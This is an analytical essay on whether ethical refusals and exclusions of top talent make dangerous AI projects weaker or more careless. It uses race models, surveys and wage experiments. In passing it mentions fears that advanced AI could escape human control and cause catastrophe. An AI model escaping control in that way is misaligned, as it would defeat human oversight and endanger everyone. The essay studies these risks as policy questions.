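# Does keeping top talent out of dangerous AI projects make them weaker or more careless?

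## What is the dispute about?

Some AI work, such as weapons and mass surveillance, repels many of the people who would be good at it. People who expect advanced AI to escape human control would add building ever more capable general systems to that list. Engineers resign from such projects or never apply, and governments and employers bar others for their own reasons. "Screening out" here means any process that keeps skilled people or firms away from a project, whether they refuse the work or somebody shuts them out.

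People make two predictions about what happens when top talent stays out of a dangerous AI project. The first is that the project becomes weaker and can do less harm, because it builds its system later or builds a worse one. The second is that the project becomes more careless and therefore more dangerous, because the people who stay away are the ones who would have run the extra test or refused to launch, and the remaining staff are worse at safety or care less about it. The first prediction is about capability, meaning how well and how soon a project can build what it intends to, and the second is about care, meaning how far it prevents unintended harm through testing, precautions and willingness to stop. Both predictions can be true of the same project at the same time.

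The argument that a project is weaker without top talent rests on how scarce that talent is. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, once advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because "There aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quoted this remark and argued that AI workers had won concessions from their employers largely because demand for them exceeded supply. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. If staff can change a company's decisions by threatening to leave, their leaving must hurt it. Some of Hassabis's own staff have since followed his advice. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts.

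Defence officials have tended to make the opposite case. Brendan McCord worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After Google withdrew from it, he told a conference that "constructive engagement" was far better than opting out. MIT Technology Review linked the speech to a wider argument that researchers who reject military work on principle give the advantage to those with looser ethical standards, including other nations. This argument combines a claim about who replaces those researchers at the Pentagon, which affects how careful its project is, with a separate claim about what rival countries build.

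### The adverse-selection argument

A short post by Sebastian Marshall on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, gives the plainest version of the prediction that AI laboratories will be more careless if top talent is kept out. The post drew little attention; Marshall's page there shows it with ten points and two comments. But Marshall lays out the reasoning in steps and concedes more than most people who argue this way.

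Marshall was partly answering an appeal by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. In *Request*, Soares (2023) asked everyone who pushes the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake to stop, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) would kill everyone if it arrived before anybody understood it. Soares still wanted such AI built eventually, and exempted alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), even where it speeds up capabilities as a side effect. Soares suggested that people who stopped could instead try to find out how modern AI systems work.

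Marshall (2023), in *Devil's Advocate*, supposes that a field is dangerous, that thoughtful and conscientious people can see this, and that somebody urges them to stay out. If few people have the background to contribute, the field slows down, and if it falls below a "critical mass" of contributors, it may stop making progress altogether. If it already has its critical mass, the work continues, but the appeal has selected against thoughtful and conscientious people, since they are the ones who listen to it. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where charging everyone the same price attracts the customers most likely to claim. Marshall believed that machine learning had passed the critical mass, and so urged thoughtful people to join the strongest teams and be "a voice of reason in the room".

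These cases overlap more than Marshall allows. A field can have enough people to keep going and still be short of them, and then a successful appeal will both slow the field and make it less scrupulous. AI companies seemed to be in that position in the years around Marshall's post. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, took their high salaries and fast hiring as signs that talent was a substantial bottleneck. So the slowdown that Marshall concedes can still occur after a field reaches critical mass. Soares's request also exempted alignment researchers, so if everyone had followed it exactly, they would have stayed, and the teams that build the models would have lost their more scrupulous members.

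Two readers replied to Marshall. One pointed out that the advice depends on how bad things already are. If a company's approach is bound to fail, a few conscientious employees change nothing and should spend their time elsewhere, but if it has a fair chance, small improvements could matter a lot. The other reader objected that conscience has no bearing on anyone's ability to build an AI that does what its makers want, and that nobody can refuse to build AI and keep a job at OpenAI. This reader is right that wanting a safe system is different from knowing how to make one, but the claim about jobs goes too far, because an engineer can delay a release or report a fault without quitting.

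### What "talent" bundles together

The word "talent" obscures that difference because it covers both technical skill, which adds to what a project can build, and safety skill, the technical ability to foresee and prevent accidents. People often also include conscience, a worker's readiness to object to harmful work, report it or refuse it. One person may have all of these or only one. *Ten people on the inside*, a post about AI companies under time pressure, describes a developer that is "incompetent" at implementing safety measures and also "unwilling" to put much effort into them, then imagines ten employees there who worry about catastrophe. Their worry alone would not make the developer competent at implementing those measures.

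Recent resignations have taken different combinations of skill and conscience from AI companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. According to the resignation post reproduced in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Anthropic therefore lost a model builder with a conscience. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, was a safety researcher, so that company lost safety skill as well. At OpenAI, nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024, according to a count by former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). A company that loses so many of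 its safety staff may build as fast as ever but foresee fewer of the dangers.

People disagree about how far technical skill and safety skill can be separated. One reader commenting on Soares's appeal argued that tools for inspecting the inside of a model speed up development because they are debugging tools. Another asked for a single major advance that such research had decisively influenced, and said that the record showed almost none. Someone then offered Hyena Hierarchy, a model design meant to handle much longer texts, whose inventors cite Anthropic's work on model internals. Whether the skills can be separated matters for both predictions. If mostly the same people have both, a project that loses its best engineers becomes both weaker and worse at safety. Otherwise, the effect depends on who leaves.

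### Ways of losing people

Who leaves depends partly on whether workers refuse to take part or are excluded. Workers who refuse do so on grounds of conscience, so the adverse-selection argument applies most directly to them. Employers and states exclude people on other grounds, such as nationality, politics, security clearance or a record of making trouble. A rule against hiring foreigners can deprive a project of much skill without making its staff any less scrupulous on average, while habitually firing people who complain makes the staff less scrupulous with little loss of skill.

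Sometimes a whole supplier quits a project or is dropped by its customer, as has happened more than once in the Pentagon's AI contracts. The project then loses the supplier's models, engineers and safety staff at once. Another company takes over the work, so the differences between the two companies' practices may matter more than the scruples of individual workers.

Employees' refusal can lead their company to refuse too. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees signed a letter against it. The threat of refusal can also change a project before anyone leaves. Belfield recounts that in the same year, 50 researchers vowed to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, a university they suspected of helping an arms company with autonomous weapons. The university soon declared that it would not work on such weapons. Neither the prediction that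 projects become weaker nor the prediction that they become more careless covers this outcome, because the threat changed the project's purpose and not its staff.

### Accident and misuse

The two predictions also tend to concern different kinds of harm. One is misuse, which is harm that somebody does on purpose with what the project built. The other is accidents, which are serious harms that the project did not intend.

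Take an imaginary government team that builds an AI agent to break into an enemy's power grid. A first-rate team delivers an agent that blacks out whichever city its owners choose. A mediocre team's agent fails against the grid's defences, so the deliberate harm never happens. But nobody on that team knew how to test the code that should confine the agent to its target, and it spreads to hospital computers at home. The same shortage of skill has cut the misuse and caused the accident. (A hopeless team's agent would not have spread anywhere, so the sum can come out either way.)

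People in this dispute talk past each other partly because they fear different harms. An engineer who refuses weapons work usually objects to what the owner intends to do, and so would welcome a weaker project. The owner, who thinks the purpose is legitimate, sees no misuse to prevent, only work that will be done badly. Soares fears an accident, a disaster that no company wants. The size of such an accident grows with capability, so a weaker project would help there too, unless it was also more careless.

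The distinction between accident and misuse has critics. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) points out that some dangers fit neither category, such as AI unsettling the balance of nuclear deterrence. Others think the word "accident" places too little blame on people. A reader commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between the two, as harm that nobody intends but somebody should have prevented. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage suits a question about staffing because careless staff do harm mainly through neglect. A definition of "accident" that excluded neglect would miss most of what the careless-project prediction is about.

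### What would settle it?

Deciding between the predictions for any one project requires knowing how good the missing people were, who replaced them, and how the project's capability and care then changed. All of this is hard to find out. Respected scientists have shunned few large projects, and those differ in country, period, budget and technology. Serious accidents are rare, so a careless project can go for years without one and appear careful. Near misses and skipped tests would be better evidence, but projects seldom publish them. The Pentagon rejected freedom-of-information requests for documents on Project Maven. 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

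Much of what outsiders do know comes from people who left. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, for example, describes opposing the Pentagon deal from inside. People who leave know the project well up to the day they go, but they cannot say much about what their replacements did.

Carelessness can also drive people out of a project. Coxon complained that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. If people leave for that reason, the projects they avoid will look careless even where the departures changed nothing. Pay data have a similar weakness. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, found that Swiss industries pay 7 to 15 per cent more for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, but warned that industries seen as immoral may differ from others in ways the data do not show.

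The main difficulty is that nobody can watch the same project run twice with different staff, so people have to imagine the comparison. In November 2025, Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to Anthropic, an AI company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains the move and describes picturing the AI landscape with and without Anthropic. Carlsmith felt worse about the version without it, but was less sure than one would like. 80,000 Hours thinks the effect of replacement is usually too hard to model to carry much weight in a decision.

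Schneider and colleagues ran a small version of the comparison in a laboratory, with 354 participants in Zurich. Participants played a game in which lying earned them more money, and the researchers noted who lied. The participants then bid for jobs. In the harmful version, a worker had to pass on a false statement about gun deaths and move charity money from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. If no person took a job, a computer did it. A human worker could give up 0.20 francs to shrink the transfer by a third, which the computer never did, so anyone who cared only about results had a reason to take the job. Honest participants still held back, and the liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to end up doing the work. There was no significant gap when the job was neutral or beneficial.

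That is good evidence for the first half of the adverse-selection argument, that conscience keeps people out even when their absence prevents nothing. The evidence is weaker for the second half, that the work then gets done with less restraint. Liars paid for the kinder option less often than the others (16 per cent of the time against 40). Yet workers in the harmful job paid to reduce the damage about 34 per cent of the time, while workers in a matching beneficial job paid to do extra good only 17 per cent of the time. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Higher wages in the harmful job explain part of the gap, and the rest could be chance. The experiment provides no evidence about skill, because the job consisted only of choosing a sentence on a screen and swapping LEGO bricks of one colour for another.

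## When would losing skilled staff lower the danger, and when would it raise it?

Suppose the people who stay away from a project would have brought both skill and care, so that without them it is less likely to succeed and more likely to have an accident. Whether the danger falls or rises depends on how large each change is. This is easiest to calculate for a project with no rivals.

### One project on its own

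A short formula gives the danger from a single project:

danger = d + p(m + aH)

Here d is the expected harm from accidents while the team is building its system, and p is the chance that the team succeeds. If it succeeds, the owner may misuse the system, which adds an expected harm of m. The finished system may also cause an accident, which has probability a and would do harm H.

In an invented example, with harm measured in arbitrary units, a well-staffed project has d = 2, p = 0.8, m = 20, a = 0.1 and H = 100. Its danger is 2 + 0.8 × (20 + 10) = 26. Then its best people leave. Accidents during development get worse, so d rises to 6, and an accident after success becomes three times as likely, so a rises to 0.3. If the chance of success falls to 0.5, the danger rises to 6 + 0.5 × (20 + 30) = 31. If it falls to 0.3, the danger drops to 21. The break-even point is p = 0.4, so the departures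 reduce the danger only if they cut the project's chance of success by more than half.

That break-even point depends heavily on what the owner would do with the system. Someone who trusts the owner completely would set m at 0. The well-staffed project then has a danger of 10, and losing staff helps only if the chance of success drops below about 0.13. Someone who expects terrible misuse might set m at 100, and then losing staff helps if the chance drops below about 0.65. These two people could therefore agree on how the departures affected the project and still disagree about whether to welcome them. A defence official who thinks the system will save lives would give m a negative value, and with m = −20 no fall in the chance of success makes up for the extra accidents.

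The danger also depends on who leaves, because technical skill, safety skill and conscience don't always occur in the same person. If only model builders leave, and this lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5 but changes nothing else, the danger falls from 26 to 17. If only safety specialists leave and p stays at 0.8, the danger rises to 46.

The formula holds H fixed, although a weaker system would probably do less damage when it went wrong. It also leaves out what could happen after a failure. The same team might succeed two years later, or a rival might succeed first.

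### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, describes c as how fast a team can go given its "talent, money, and other resources", so losing skilled staff lowers c. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

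A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ at best. Letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. The rival prefers to let the leader win as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

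With e = 1 this means that the leader can afford precautions exactly equal to its lead. Let the leader have a capability of 1.2 and the rival 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Now take staff away:

- If the leader loses 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.
- If the rival loses 0.3, the gap widens to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 per cent.
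- If the leader loses 0.8, the rival takes over the lead with a gap of 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent.

Refusing to work for the follower makes this race safer, but refusing to work for the leader makes it more dangerous until the teams are level, when disaster is certain. If the leader keeps losing people after that, its rival pulls ahead and takes more care. But the old leader would have to lose 1.0 of its original 1.2 before the risk fell back to 50 per cent. The danger rises faster if the people who leave the leader join the rival, because the rival then gains skill as the leader loses it.

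An appeal to the whole field, like the one Soares made, would presumably take staff from both teams. If each team loses the same amount of capability, the gap and the risk stay the same. If each loses a quarter of its capability, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.375 and the risk of an accident rises to about 63 per cent, though the model doesn't include any benefit from delay.

### When teams cannot see each other's strength

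Real teams keep secrets, and Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows its own capability but only the range of the others'. In that case, cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether the team is strong or weak. The added risk matters only if the team wins, which a weak team rarely does, so weak teams choose less safety. For two teams, the formula is s = c/(e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where s is a team's safety, c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. With e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability.

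The same losses of staff then have these effects:

| Who loses staff | Capabilities afterwards | Disaster risk, capabilities public | Disaster risk, capabilities private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.2 and 0.7 | 50% | 40% |
| Leader loses 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% | 55% |
| Rival loses 0.3 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 20% | 40% |
| Leader loses 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 70% | 65% |
| Each loses a quarter | 0.9 and 0.525 | 63% | 55% |

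When capabilities are private, a rival's loss of skilled staff has no effect, because the leader never finds out that it could relax. But resignations at AI companies are often public, and a publicized walkout at the rival might reassure the leader.

Marshall's adverse-selection argument was that the people who remain would be less scrupulous. In both versions of the race model, even if the remaining staff are as scrupulous as before, a leader that loses people cuts precautions because its lead is no longer large enough to allow them. A real project might suffer both effects at once.

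*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that participants who were behind in a race tended to choose unsafe development more often. The study analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a participant could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move a step and a half and earn more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a participant who went on to win or tie, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

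The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered different hypotheses, about the size of the risk and participants' appetite for it, and the data supported neither. They looked at race position afterwards. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead was associated with safer play, but the result was significant only if the analysis included each participant's first move, and then barely (p = 0.048). For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The opponent's last move was a much better predictor, with people playing unsafe after the other player did. If AI companies behave like that, a weakened team that starts to cut corners could lead a stronger one to do the same.

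### If safety is a skill

In the 2013 model, safety is purely a choice. Any team can have perfect safety if it is willing to go slowly enough, so losing staff only slows it down. That is hard to believe of a team whose testing experts have left. In the example where the rival loses 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, but it will reach that level only if it employs people who know how to.

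Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race in which safety depends partly on knowledge. Two states learn about a technology over time. A state that knows more can deploy a more powerful version, or an equally powerful one with less risk of a disaster. At each stage, either state can also wait until it understands the technology better. This is closer to how skilled staff affect a project, since the same expertise makes it both stronger and safer.

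The change can reverse the finding that a wide gap is safe. If the two states are bitter enemies and the trailing state's technology works reasonably well, the trailing state will take the risk of deploying it before understanding it. Catching up would lower the risk, because that state could then get the same performance more safely. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state's technology is poor, the trailing state holds back and a gap is safer than a tie.

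Refusing to work for the follower could therefore help or hurt. Losing some of its experts might make a patient competitor desperate, but losing enough of them would make it give up. The 20 per cent case in the table assumes that nothing goes wrong on the way.

Losing safety skill may also do less damage than the single-project formula implies. Drivers may go faster once they have seat belts, and AI developers may respond to safety improvements in a similar way. Modeling Cooperation, a group that made an interactive version of a model by Trager and four co-authors, describes how a company that learns to make its systems safer can use the improvement to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Competition can cancel the whole safety gain. By the same logic, a company that knows it has lost its safety experts might settle for a less powerful system, and its overall risk would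 then rise less than the loss of skill alone would suggest.

But a company that cares little about safety may already be building the most powerful system it can. Such a company can't respond to a safety improvement by building a more powerful system, so in this model any improvement reduces the risk. By the same reasoning, losing safety staff should do the most harm at the most reckless companies, which careful people are most inclined to avoid. The offsetting effect also depends on managers realising what they have lost, and they may not if the people who would have warned them have just left.

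Sending talent to whichever team cares more about safety may not reduce the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a similar policy, in which a government subsidises the more safety-conscious teams in a race. Each team splits its spending between safety and performance. The subsidies did not reliably make the race safer when the favoured team was only a little more safety-conscious than its competitors. Skilled recruits are not the same as a subsidy, but a team can use either to go faster.

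### What the teams believe

The teams in the 2013 model also all know how bad a disaster would be and how much each precaution would slow them down, whereas AI developers disagree about both. A team whose managers think a disaster is impossible has no reason to give up any of its lead to take precautions, so the formula Δ/e would overstate its care however far ahead it was. If the staff who leave had been persuading managers that the danger was real, their departure could change the team's beliefs as well as its abilities.

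A country that is ahead can also race as if it were behind because it misjudges its rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the intercontinental missile race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its missile production, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the United States rushed to build more. By 1961, when it discovered the error, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The danger in this case was a rapid arms build-up, so it shows how such a belief affects speed better than how it affects accidents. A government that cannot recruit the engineers it wants might make the same mistake if it notices its own shortages more readily than its rival's.

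A team can also be too confident of its own virtue. If it believes its system would be safer than a rival's, it has an extra motive to finish first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "Saviour's Trap". Conscientious recruits could therefore make a project both more careful and more determined to win.

### Luck, and accidents by the losing team

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, so even a small gain in speed is valuable to teams that are close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck by making each team's chance of winning depend on the difference between the scores and on a number they call decisiveness. A team that leads by 0.5 wins about 73 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 2, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is 10.

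When luck counts for a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so teams take fewer risks. As decisiveness falls towards zero, both sides choose full safety. Losing some staff should then affect the leader's care much less than the jump from 50 to 80 per cent suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which approach will work. If they are right, the warning against weakening the leader applies mainly near the end of a race, when everyone can see what remains to be done.

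They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Losing teams run tests too. In the basic model with e = 1, the follower takes no precautions at all, but this adds no risk because it never gets to use its system. If a quarter of overall safety depended on the loser, and both teams made the same choices as before, the risk after the rival lost 0.3 would be 40 per cent instead of 20. But the teams would choose differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when hostile teams share responsibility for safety in this way, each takes less care, since part of the benefit goes to the other side. Weakening the follower still looks better than weakening the leader in this example, but a weak and reckless follower could cause a disaster itself.

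### Delay, restraint and the number of teams

The 2013 model does not include time, so it cannot account for any benefit from slowing the field down. Several newer models can, and they also allow for competitors holding back out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is high enough, the leader may pause to let the follower catch up, after which both advance no faster than the threshold rises.

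Lasting restraint is impossible if the risk per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how much its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the risk above the threshold is a constant 0.6. If g is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 and restraint can last. If g drops to 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and each firm does better by racing. A field that lost its alignment researchers could therefore also lose its best chance of an agreed slowdown. This counts against the seat-belt argument that better safety knowledge tempts firms to go faster.

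Fudenberg and Koh also found that the leader has less reason to pause and wait when the follower slows down. Taking staff from the follower, the safest option in the table, might therefore persuade the leader to keep racing instead. Armstrong and colleagues found that bitter rivals are safer when they cannot see each other's capabilities, but Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to keep up, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A lead is useful even to a team that wants restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a follower that breaks an agreement must first erase the lead, which gives the leader time to react, and a leader that has lost staff would have less time.

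If skilled people avoid the whole industry, the effect on danger may depend on how many firms there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. With few firms, it can also reduce the chance that the result is catastrophic, because developers can put more into safety alongside capability, according to the University of Chicago Harris School's (2026) account of the work. Past a critical number of firms, extra resources raise that chance instead.

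If skilled staff count among those resources, a general shortage would always delay the eventual system. It would make that system more dangerous if a few firms dominated the race and less dangerous if many were competing. The dividing line is the number of firms at which reaching general intelligence stops being worth the risk to the firms themselves. Above that number, they keep racing only because the others do. Firms disagree about how large the risk is, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the industry is above or below that number.

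If only one laboratory loses staff, the delay may be small. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. These figures rest on a scenario that Gan borrowed as an illustration, so they are less useful than the comparison between slowing one laboratory and slowing all three. When only one laboratory slows to the pace set by the rule, the other two slow part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan holds each laboratory's safety effort fixed, so the benefit would be even smaller if the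 laboratory that slowed down had also lost safety staff.

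## Do ethical objections keep the most skilled people out?

The calculations above assume that a project people object to ends up with worse staff, but it might not. There may be few objectors, or they may be no better at the job than the people who stay, and an employer with enough money can pay people to set their objections aside.

### What AI workers told surveys

Researchers were most strongly opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose targets and fire by themselves once a person has switched them on. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 replied (17 per cent). Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed researchers in their own country working on such weapons, and another 16 per cent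 somewhat opposed it. If their own organisation took up the work, 55 per cent said they would avoid the project and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. Only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics software, and 44 per cent supported it.

Engineers in industry were more divided. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020, and 160 (4 per cent) replied. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 per cent were positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative.

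The answers depended heavily on what the project was for. Each respondent read about one imaginary contract, picked at random. 86 per cent were willing to work on predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, compared with 42 per cent for augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective. These percentages are rough because only about 20 people read each description, but the gap is wide and Zhang and colleagues found a similar one.

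*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the research institute RAND, drew on a larger survey. Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND collected 1,178 replies from software engineers at technology companies and defence contractors, and from graduates of top computer science departments. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two American surveys, gives the response rate as 1.1 per cent. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Nearly 90 per cent thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

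So few people replied that any of these results could be quite inaccurate. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, two Pentagon offices paid for the RAND survey, and this funding may have discouraged some critics from answering. Aiken and colleagues tested for that problem in their own survey by removing the references to defence from some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. A bigger weakness is that the surveys are between five and seven years old, and the people who answered them had in mind AI systems that could do far less than current ones.

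In all three surveys, most objectors nevertheless opposed particular uses. A project to build autonomous weapons would put off far more people than one to schedule supply trucks, even if the employer and pay were the same.

### The price of an objection

People who object to a kind of work in a survey may still take the job. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) studied 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States during their job searches. Most of the figures come from the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. Respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job. While 48 per cent had no concern about the military using their work, 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents guessed that only 17 per cent of people in their field shared that concern,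 so students who object may not realise how many others agree with them.

Abdalla and colleagues then told students when their applications contradicted their concerns, for example if they worried about privacy but had applied to a company with a poor record on it. Only 55 per cent of these students said they were now less likely to apply. Some of the rest wrote that the salary and the name on their CV mattered more, and others that somebody else would do the job anyway. One would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". The sample is small, and graduates were facing a bad job market, which makes it harder to turn down work on ethical grounds. Experienced AI engineers can do so more easily.

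Economists have a way of putting a price on such scruples. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned "exorbitant rewards" because respectable people looked down on the work. In the model that Schneider and colleagues use, a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θI ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of effort, I is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much the worker minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. People with a low θ accept first, and the employer has to raise the wage until the last person it needs agrees. If it pays everyone the same, the least scrupulous workers get extra pay for immorality that doesn't bother them.

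In this model, a project that depends on rare specialists will have a more conscientious staff than one that needs ordinary programmers, as long as skill and scruples are unrelated and the project can afford the specialists. Suppose a contested project needs 100 people. If 10,000 people could do the work, it can fill every post from the least scrupulous 1 per cent and pay almost nothing extra. If only 200 people could do it, half of them have to say yes, so the wage must be high enough to persuade someone with average scruples. A project that can't afford that wage will be short of people.

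To measure the premium, Schneider and colleagues asked people in Switzerland to rate industries from very moral to very immoral. Weapons manufacturing and the tobacco trade were among those rated immoral. The researchers then compared wages between industries, adjusting for differences in workers' age, experience and managerial duties, among other things, and arrived at the premium of 7 to 15 per cent. They do not list education among these controls, although they chose some of the comparison industries for having similarly educated workers. Part of the premium might therefore be ordinary pay for better-qualified staff. If so, the industries that people disapprove of would be getting more skilled workers than others, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts.

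Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by changing only the morality of a job. Before the study with the gun-lobby donations, Schneider and colleagues ran another in Zurich, in which 240 participants competed over 15 rounds for work as advisers. In the harmful version, an adviser had to recommend the one option out of ten that reduced a donation for treating children with malaria, while assuring the client that it would save the most children. People who had lied in an earlier game offered to do this job 91 per cent of the time, and the others 62 per cent. About a fifth of the more honest group never offered, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs and the harmless version paid only about 3. The harmful job paid roughly 1.5 to 3 francs more than the harmless one, and the difference did not shrink as participants saw others making money.

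Conscience kept some people out of the harmful job at any wage they could ask for, but nearly four in five of the more honest group offered to do it at least once. The sums involved were smaller than a Silicon Valley salary, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would resist larger sums for longer, because the stakes feel more serious, or give in sooner, because the money would change their lives.

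### What attracts skilled people

If a bad reputation costs an employer money, a good one should save some. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited online workers for a fictitious company and for a real start-up, and found that people who read about the employer's social responsibility asked for less pay. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hedblom, Hickman and List, in which a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented attracted substantially more applicants, which gives an employer more choice. Applicants drawn to such firms may also be better colleagues. IZA World of Labor's research overview, *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, describes laboratory evidence that socially responsible groups are more productive, partly because they attract cooperative people.

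A good reputation has drawbacks too. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2017) reports an experiment with more than 3,000 hired workers, in which 20 per cent more of them shirked when the employer introduced social responsibility. People who feel they have already done their share of good may allow themselves to slack, which psychologists call moral licensing. Schneider and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason participants with the beneficial job so rarely paid to do extra good. In their study, honest participants were also no more likely than liars to end up in that job. Conscientious people who avoid a dangerous project may therefore not gather at a safer one.

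Contested projects also have attractions. When Aiken and colleagues asked about the benefits of Pentagon AI work, respondents chose interesting problems most often, and a majority also chose access to resources they could not get elsewhere. Few saw low prestige as a drawback. Of the respondents who were positive about Pentagon work, 40 per cent said that a greater foreign threat to the United States would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 per cent of those who were negative.

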